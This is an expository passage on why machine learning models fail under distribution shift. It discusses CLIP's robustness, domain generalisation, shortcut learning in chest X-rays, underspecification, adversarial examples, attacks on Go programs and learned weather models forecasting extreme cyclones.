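It may be possible to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. One method runs several networks on unlabelled pictures from the new setting and counts how often they agree, assuming that they agree less where they are less accurate. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods of this kind. Agreement had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.93 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and 0.98 on microscope pictures of cells from *WILDS*. These correlations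 are high, but a rank correlation only measures whether the estimates are in the right order, so it could be close to 1 even if every estimate were 20 points too high.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data also fails for tumour slides, one of the tasks where it would matter most. Miller and colleagues found that networks with the same 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95% at the new one. The scores still varied after the researchers averaged each kind of network over ten training runs. For small pictures with random noise added, the line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy, but it explained 93% when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures.

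Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under distribution shift. In those cases, anyone who selects models by their ordinary test score, as is common, will unknowingly discard the ones that do best under the shift.

Recent work suggests that the line owes part of its neatness to how researchers compute it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, point out that an average over mixed examples can conceal a reversal within them. Suppose that 80% of the new pictures are of an ordinary kind and 20% are of an awkward kind:

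| | Ordinary kind | Awkward kind | All new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker network | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Stronger network | 90% | 40% | 80% |

The stronger network has the higher overall score, but it is a bad choice for anyone who mostly works with the awkward kind of image. Salaudeen and his co-authors wrote a program that searches for subsets of images on which the stronger network does worse, and it found them in widely used tests.

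Given enough pictures, a search like this will always find some that the better networks get wrong. The finding matters because the pictures in these subsets had something recognisable in common, as they would if the errors came from a particular hospital or habitat. So the line describes averages over the mixture of pictures the researchers collected, and it may not hold for a user with a different mixture.

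### What CLIP gained

If most models fall on one line, a model that lies above it has something the others lack. Researchers call its height above the line effective robustness. For a model $f$ with accuracy $a_{\text{old}}$ on the familiar test and $a_{\text{new}}$ on the shifted one, it is

$$E(f) = a_{\text{new}}(f) - L\big(a_{\text{old}}(f)\big),$$

where $L$ is the line fitted to models that learned only from the familiar data. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, Recht's figures give $L(a) = 1.11a - 20.2$, in percentage points.

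In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP became the first model to rise far above the line. It was trained on 400 million web pictures and their accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the lists for matching pairs more similar. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It needs no training on ImageNet's labelled pictures.

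One version of CLIP scored 63.4% on the original ImageNet test. It scored 56.0% on the rebuilt test, where the line predicts 50.2%, so its effective robustness is nearly 6 points. The gain was far larger on ImageNet-Sketch, a test of black-and-white drawings. A network trained only on ImageNet that scores 68% on the original test would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP scored 42.3% on them, despite its lower score on the original test.

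In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues traced the gain mainly to the distribution of the training data, rather than to the use of language or the training objective, according to Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. People often take the finding to show that varied data helps, which it can do in two ways. A network that has seen many kinds of photograph may learn what a dog looks like in general, and so recognise one in a drawing. Or the web may contain many drawings of dogs, in which case CLIP does well on the sketches because they are within its training distribution.

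### Taking the drawings away

In a 2023 experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training pictures that most closely matched the test pictures. They used LAION, an open collection of web pictures with captions, and first cut it to about 200 million pictures by deleting duplicates. About 3% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in the full collection. A network trained on the full collection classified 69% of these sketches correctly, compared with 35% of those with no similar counterpart, which gave reason to suspect that close matches raised accuracy.

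For every test sketch, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training data, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch, 8.3 million in all. A new CLIP network trained from scratch on the remaining pictures had an accuracy of 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2% before the deletion but still about 30 points above the line. Near-copies of the test pictures had helped a little but could not explain most of the gain.

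Millions of other drawings were still in the training data, so that result was weaker evidence that CLIP generalises than it looked. The next experiment removed the whole style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, ambiguous or renditions, which are sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. They used these labels to train a classifier to sort the rest, and set it strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures it classed as natural were natural. This left 57 million pictures classed as natural. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained pictures of the wrong kind.

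They trained CLIP networks on different sets of 57 million pictures and got these accuracies on the cleaned tests:

| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on drawings when its training data contained none. The proportion lost was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap. The researchers conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation outside the training distribution.

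"Illusion" is a little strong. An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, so natural pictures clearly taught the networks something about drawings. Networks that had seen more photographs also needed far fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy on drawings. The network trained without drawings had the same effective robustness as the others on the rebuilt ImageNet test and on photographs taken from odd angles or chosen to be difficult, so some of what CLIP gained from the web didn't depend on having seen drawings.

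The two experiments agree better than their titles suggest. The first removed the drawings that most resembled the test images, but at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were still renditions, so drawing remained a familiar style. The second removed the style itself. This is close to the distinction between a new combination of familiar values and a new value, and CLIP performed much better on the new combination. However, nobody had yet shown that a network can learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog, because the first experiment did not remove every sketch of a dog.

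In the table, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on natural pictures by less than a percentage point and more than doubled it on renditions. When engineers can foresee a shift and pictures of it exist, adding them to the training data works very well, and the makers of language models rely on much the same remedy. This is a real reply to the critics, but it works by extending the training data to cover the shift. It does little for a hospital whose new scanner produces pictures of a kind that nobody has yet put on the web.

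### Training methods made for the purpose

Engineers have also tried to change how networks learn from existing data. In domain generalisation, a network trains on data from several known settings, such as four hospitals, and must then work in a fifth. Researchers have devised many methods for this, including CORAL and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). CORAL penalises a network when the statistics of its internal features differ between hospitals. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between hospitals. Both are meant to stop the network relying on anything peculiar to one hospital.

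Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets under equal conditions. Ordinary training matched the best published results when carefully implemented. Part of the difficulty is choosing each method's settings, because the engineer has no labelled data from the new source, such as a hospital outside the training data, to guide the choice. A researcher who uses such data without disclosing it will report inflated accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

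Koh and colleagues got much the same result on their more realistic tasks. On the tumour slides, ordinary training scored 70.3% at the new hospital, and three special methods scored between 59.5% and 68.4%. The one clear success was in spotting abusive online comments, where a method that concentrates on the group with the worst results raised that group's accuracy from 56% to 70%, still below the 92% average.

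Another approach adapts the network after deployment by training it on its own predictions for unlabelled data from the new setting. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that this helped on the tumour slides but not on the cell or satellite pictures. The paper's explanation is that a single new hospital changes every slide in a similar way, while the other two tests mix many different settings.

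Some special methods now score higher than ordinary training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on a standard test in which networks train on three styles of picture and then classify pictures in a fourth. Ordinary training averages 83.8%, and the special methods range from 81.1% to 87.3%. Several of the leading methods also use different network designs, which may account for some of the best method's 3.5-point lead. The method with the highest average did slightly worse than ordinary training when the unfamiliar style was sketches.

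Even those small differences may be hard to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the settings in the standard tests are not well separated, and that the tests are too easy for large models like CLIP, possibly because they have already seen pictures like those in the tests.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) makes a more basic objection, that many popular tests of special training methods leave out the problem they are meant to measure. These methods are supposed to help when a clue that worked in training becomes misleading, as when a network has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. If a test contains no such shift, ordinary training would come out on top, and accuracy on new data, plotted against accuracy on the original data, would fall on a line. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks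 for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that standard training on very large data sets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

An earlier medical study fits this explanation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted false clues in the training data and reversed them in the test data. The special methods beat ordinary training by a significant margin only when the false clue was extremely strong. Ordinary training then did worse than chance because the network relied completely on the clue. The special methods did better, but still far worse than a network trained on data without the false clue.

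## Why learned features fail

In that medical experiment, the researchers planted the false clues, but ordinary data contain similar ones by accident. A network that relies on them can pass its test and then fail at another hospital. This is the best-known explanation of why premise (3) often holds. Networks can also fail when the data contain no misleading clues, because one training recipe can produce many networks that score the same on the test but behave differently in use. They can also fail on pictures that look ordinary but that someone has carefully altered.

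### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The held-out test pictures followed the same pattern, so all three rules would work on them too. When the objects appeared in other places, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

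This is the same problem as the cats, the dogs and the yellow pixel, except that nobody expected a network to learn the pixel rule, and this one did learn the position rule. It favoured position because of how the engineers had built and trained it. The usual loss function provides little signal for further learning once a simple rule predicts the labels, and which rules count as simple depends on the network's structure. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have used the position rule here.

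For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger data sets will remove shortcuts. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a model learns the grass rule as well from a million photographs of cows as from a thousand. Photographs of cows on beaches would help, and engineers have had some success breaking particular shortcuts by changing the training data, but someone has to know about the shortcut first.

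Animals and people also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colours of its walls. Rats see colour very poorly, and these were smelling the paint instead. Similarly, a student may do well in a multiple-choice exam by memorising the textbook rather than understanding it. So another kind of learning would not necessarily avoid shortcuts.

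### The hospital in the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

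| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The other two were the drops in Indiana for networks trained on a single hospital's X-rays. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so all the Indiana scores are imprecise.

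In the bottom row, the network trained on both hospitals' X-rays did far better on a mixture of new ones than either of the other networks had done on X-rays from its own hospital. But on each hospital's X-rays separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital. It had hardly become better at finding pneumonia, but on the mixture it could exploit the difference in how often X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, which was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH.

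A program could score well on these X-rays by identifying only the hospital. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Given a random pair, one with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly whenever the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which happens 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. The resulting AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ranked their test X-rays by hospital alone and got 0.861.

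A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital. The researchers suspect that the other clues were subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their X-rays.

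None of this proves that the shortcut harmed diagnosis elsewhere, and the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of the X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the shares were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The stronger shortcut raised the score at those two hospitals by 0.16, while the score in Indiana fell by 0.09. The size of that fall is uncertain because Indiana had so few cases, but the other three unequal training sets also led to lower scores there than the balanced one.

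### COVID-19 and the markings on the film

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The groups had often taken the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and the rest from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a data set of this kind, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific articles and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH.

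Networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out X-rays but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Measured from the 0.5 expected from guessing, that loss would lower a nearly perfect AUC to about 0.75. Simpler networks did no better. To check whether the Spanish patients had less visible disease, the researchers counted as positive only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

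They then looked for the parts of the images the networks were using. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, and the edges of the picture. To confirm this, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. Putting the positive X-ray's marker on the negative one multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and the opposite swap divided the odds by nearly 300. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, no more than about four had a larger effect.

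The networks probably also picked up some real signs of disease, since the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that these signs accounted for a minority of the performance. The University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) makes a stronger claim in its summary, that the models ignored clinically significant indicators. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

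Engineers reply that anyone can find such shortcuts by testing at several sites, as both of these studies did. This works for shortcuts that differ between sites, but some are the same everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network might learn to look for the tube, pass its test at every hospital, and miss untreated patients. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals too, so a network that used sex as a clue to COVID-19 might also pass a test at those hospitals.

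Engineers can also check the data before training a medical model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that are each trained to detect one irrelevant property. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the property is a potential shortcut. This method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists put together, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This is encouraging, but the method only finds differences that someone thought to look for. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on positive and negative X-rays from a single region of Spain, and those networks still did badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

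### Fifty networks from one recipe

According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave's team audited hundreds of networks because randomness in training means that one training recipe can produce a range of models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good scores on held-out data.

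Underspecification differs from the problem with the X-rays. Surgeons often draw in ink around a mole they think is cancerous, and a network trained on such photographs must use the ink to get the best possible test score. Every network trained on them will therefore tend to rely on the ink. With an underspecified recipe, a network with the right features may score just as well as one with the wrong features, and the engineer gets one or the other by chance.

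D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

$$r = \beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal $r$ but not $\beta$ or $D$. Suppose cases grow by 10% a day. This fits $D = 2$ with $\beta = 0.6$, and it fits $D = 20$ with $\beta = 0.15$. The two versions agree about every case so far, but in the first the epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once, and in the second with about 30%. A program that fits the early data will return one version or the other depending on where its search happened to start.

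The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same ImageNet pictures. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The researchers also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all starting from the same earlier training on a much larger collection. They then tested the copies on ImageNet pictures with strong artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

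| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would be about half a point apart on ordinary pictures and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not help, because D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between that score and the scores on damaged pictures. (This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. Those lines compare networks of very different accuracy, while these copies all have nearly the same accuracy and scatter around one point.)

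The table also shows that underspecification explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Every ResNet lost around 50 points on ObjectNet, and the seed hardly mattered. Most of the drop is common to all the copies, so it must come from the data or the design.

Differences between copies matter more when someone must approve one particular system. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in diabetics, then tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, but the researchers calculate that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference in variation. Two copies had almost identical calibration (agreement between stated confidence and how often the network is right) on all four familiar cameras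 but clearly different calibration on the new one.

A regulator who approves such a system on its ordinary test score cannot know which of the possible networks the company has. If the company later retrains it with the same recipe and gets the same score, the new network may behave differently in a clinic with an unfamiliar camera. The regulator would therefore need to test the exact network that will be used on patients, under the conditions the clinic expects, and repeat the tests after each retraining. D'Amour and colleagues likewise call for explicit tests of any behaviour that the ordinary test does not guarantee. Their results also show that better behaviour need not reduce ordinary accuracy. If ten copies tie on the ordinary test, a company can keep the one that does best on the additional tests.

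### Adversarial examples

So far nobody was trying to make the networks fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model errs. In the notation used for training, the attacker takes a picture $x$ with label $y$ and looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; l\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big).$$

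The condition under the "max" means that no number in the picture may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. Both can use back-propagation, which can also calculate how much each pixel contributes to the loss.

Changing each number in the picture by a small amount $\delta_i$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the $i$-th number. The attacker gets the largest rise by moving every number by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, which gives $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Each number contributes very little, but Inception v3, a Google network, takes in about 268,000 of them per picture. If the slopes are similar in size, the coordinated change raises the loss roughly 500 times (about the square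 root of 268,000) as much as a typical random change of the same size, because the random contributions mostly cancel.

Zhang and colleagues used this network, Inception v3, for their photograph of the Alps. *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* cites a 2018 paper led by Dong Yinpeng, now of Fangcun AI, as the source of the attack. The network classified the original photograph correctly with 94.39% confidence, but after ten small steps of this kind, it classified the altered one as a dog with 99.99% confidence. Anyone who used its confidence to decide which answers to check would have trusted the wrong answer more than the right one. This supports premise (4), at least for inputs that an attacker has prepared.

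Zhang and colleagues blame incomplete, noisy data and the networks' tendency to learn fragments. In one network, for example, a unit responds most strongly to a small pattern on a bird's head. Altered pictures of a person, a beer bottle and a horse contained a similar pattern, and the network classified them all as birds.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a different explanation. Suppose that there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and that a feature $h(x)$ is a number computed from the picture. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that $E[\,y\,h(x)\,] > 0$. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change:

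$$E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,h(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Ilyas and colleagues argue that many features are useful but not robust, and that networks learn them because they lower the loss, as other useful features do.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They chose a random category for each training picture, altered the picture imperceptibly until a network put it in that category, and changed the label to match. To a person, most of the labels now looked wrong, such as dogs labelled as cats. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels. It got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the imperceptible changes had linked the training pictures to their new labels, so those changes must have contained patterns that also appear in unaltered pictures of the same categories.

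This result counts against the explanation based on noisy data. If adversarial changes only exploited noise that a network had memorised, a second network could not have learned anything from them about real pictures. The result also means that more and cleaner photographs from the same source would not remove the weakness, because the patterns are present in the photographs and help to classify them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning.

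### Go programs

Go is another test of the idea that imperfect data are to blame. Zhang and colleagues count it among the tasks that suit current methods, because the players see the whole board, the rules are explicit and data are easy to generate. One version of AlphaGo played hundreds of millions of games against itself, they write, while people have played only about 30 million in the game's history. Go also involves no cameras or measurement errors. If imperfect physical data caused the fragility, Go programs should not have it.

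Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering them towards an unusual kind of position that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. The program was weak enough at Go in general that human amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned to use the same method without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman programs.

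So this kind of failure does not require noisy data, though it may still require incomplete data. Go has roughly $10^{170}$ legal positions, and a program trained by playing itself mostly encounters those that arise between similar players. The attacker moved the game to a different distribution, as premise (1) would suggest. Part of Zhang's diagnosis therefore still holds, but the incompleteness does not come from measuring the physical world, and better measurement would not fix it. KataGo also has the exact rules built in and uses them to search ahead, so adding some explicit knowledge to a learned system was not enough to prevent the failure.

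Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, repeating many rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of network. Some of these protected the program against known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks exploited the same general weakness as the old one. It is discouraging that the weakness was so hard to repair in a game with fixed rules, even after the researchers knew what it was.

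### What protection costs

Engineers have made more progress with pictures. The main method is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered pictures:

$$\min_\theta \; E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} l\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to about 3% of the brightness range. An ordinary network classified 95% of unaltered pictures correctly and less than 5% of attacked ones. Adversarial training lowered the first figure to 87% and raised the second to 46%. It also took several times as much computing, because every training step includes an attack.

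Many other defences proved ineffective. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks often break them quickly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each. One came from Zhang's own group, which had trained several networks to disagree about wrong answers so that one attack would not fool them all.

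By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had raised the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures to 74%, as reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The best networks were by then close to 100% accurate on pictures that had not been attacked. They predict that larger networks and more data will bring slow gains that level off at around 90%. They estimate that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked pictures no longer clearly show the original object. The gap between networks and people is therefore smaller than the gap between networks and a perfect score, but it is still about 16 points on tiny pictures in ten categories, after years of work on this one test. Wang Lihong's complaint in September 2026 about minor changes in the input was an old one, but these figures give little reason to think it was out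 of date.

Certified defences avoid the contest between attackers and defenders by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture and take the network's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network gives that answer with probability at least $p$ (where $p$ is more than one half), the answer cannot change unless the total change to the picture exceeds

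$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit again, and the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On ImageNet, the method certified correct answers for 49% of the pictures under any total change below 0.5, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A total change of 0.5 spread evenly over a picture of about 150,000 numbers alters each by roughly 0.13% of the brightness range, less than one step on the usual 256-step scale. The guarantee therefore covers only small changes, and not changes such as a new viewpoint or a new scanner, which can alter every pixel by far more. It also requires the network to classify a very large number of noisy copies of every picture.

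How much this matters outside the laboratory depends on who is using the system. The calculation with the slopes suggests that ordinary noise will almost never line up the way an attack does, so a network may be easy to fool deliberately and still work well on ordinary photographs. KataGo still beats nearly everyone who plays it without knowing the trick. Wu Jiangxing's point that most AI failures involve no attacker is another reason not to treat adversarial examples as a measure of general reliability. In a hospital, an unfamiliar scanner is probably a much greater danger than a doctored X-ray. But people try to get past spam filters every day, and would do the same with many of the military systems DARPA had in mind, so the worst case is part of normal operation for those uses.

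## Extrapolation in weather forecasting and robotics

Zhang Bo's complaint about incomplete data concerns measurements of the physical world, and few fields have more of those than weather forecasting. It is also a good test of premise (3), because a warming climate keeps breaking records and forecasters have a rival method based on the equations of physics. Robots face a similar test whenever someone moves a camera or rearranges a table.

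### How a learned weather model works

A conventional forecasting model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and solves the equations of motion for air, heat and moisture in short time steps. It uses cruder formulas for anything too small for its grid, such as the rising air inside a thundercloud. Developers check and tune the model against past weather, but the equations work the same way at a temperature nobody has measured.

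A learned model replaces the equations with a network. Let $x(t)$ be the state of the atmosphere at time $t$. For FourCastNet, an early model from Nvidia, this means 20 quantities at each of about a million points. The network computes

$$x(t + 6\text{ hours}) = M_\theta\big(x(t)\big).$$

FourCastNet predicts the weather six hours ahead and uses each output as its next input, so 20 steps make a five-day forecast. Training works much as it does for an image classifier, with the weather six hours later as the label. FourCastNet and most of its rivals learned from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physical model. The learned models therefore get some physics indirectly, through the data.

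Deep-learning models forecast ordinary weather extremely well. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, reports that Google's GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. Google's GenCast produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is, and it beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

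ECMWF has run its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physical model since 25 February 2025. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physical models by up to 20%, including on tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

AIFS takes its starting conditions from ECMWF's physical system, so each upgrade to that system changes its inputs, as a new scanner does for a hospital's model. The latest upgrade went live on 12 May 2026. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that some of the learned model's scores got worse, most of all in the Arctic, and that training on data from a prototype of the upgraded system reduced the decline. Even in the Arctic, the ensemble version of AIFS still generally beat the physical model at predicting observed temperatures near the ground. ECMWF could prepare for this shift because it was making the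 change itself and could produce training data in advance, but nobody can produce observations of a storm stronger than any on record.

### Cyclones taken out of the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) hid strong cyclones from a model during training and then asked it to forecast some. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every moment from 1979 to 2015 at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top of the scale. They then trained FourCastNet from scratch on the remaining data, and did the same with several other versions of the dataset. They trained the model five times on each version, with different random starting weights.

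The test was 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

| Data removed before training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones (also a quarter of the data) | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic only | Every storm in that ocean strengthens, many to well below 970 hPa |

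Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, shows how bad the failure was. The models trained with strong cyclones in their data predicted this intensification about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. Every forecast from the models trained without them showed Lee weakening at first, then strengthening so slowly that its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. When the researchers started these models from an already strong storm, the models forecast that it would weaken towards the pressures in their training data.

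Nothing in these forecasts indicated that they were wrong, which supports premise (4). The usual scores didn't reveal the error either, because models trained with and without strong cyclones were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of the strong ones. A forecasting centre that chose between them on those scores could easily have picked a model that misses the most destructive storms.

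The result for single oceans is more encouraging. A model trained without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific, but with strong cyclones elsewhere, could still forecast some in the Western Pacific. For 3 of the 13 storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. It mostly did not learn that strong cyclones occur only in other oceans, although it could have, because its inputs implicitly contain the location.

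The experiment has limits. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it takes little compute to train, and they only speculate that newer models and other kinds of extreme weather would give the same result. They also tested a wide gap, from storms no stronger than Category 2 in training to Category 5 storms in the test, while a forecasting centre that trains on all the data would usually face a storm only somewhat stronger than the strongest in that data.

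Learned models have had mixed results on real events. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred in other regions. Hong Kong had a record four rainstorms of the highest warning level within eight days in the summer of 2025. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (Chan and Kwok, 2025) reports that learned models captured two major ones, including at a lead time of one week. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Huawei's Pangu-Weather beat physical models on cyclone tracks in general but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

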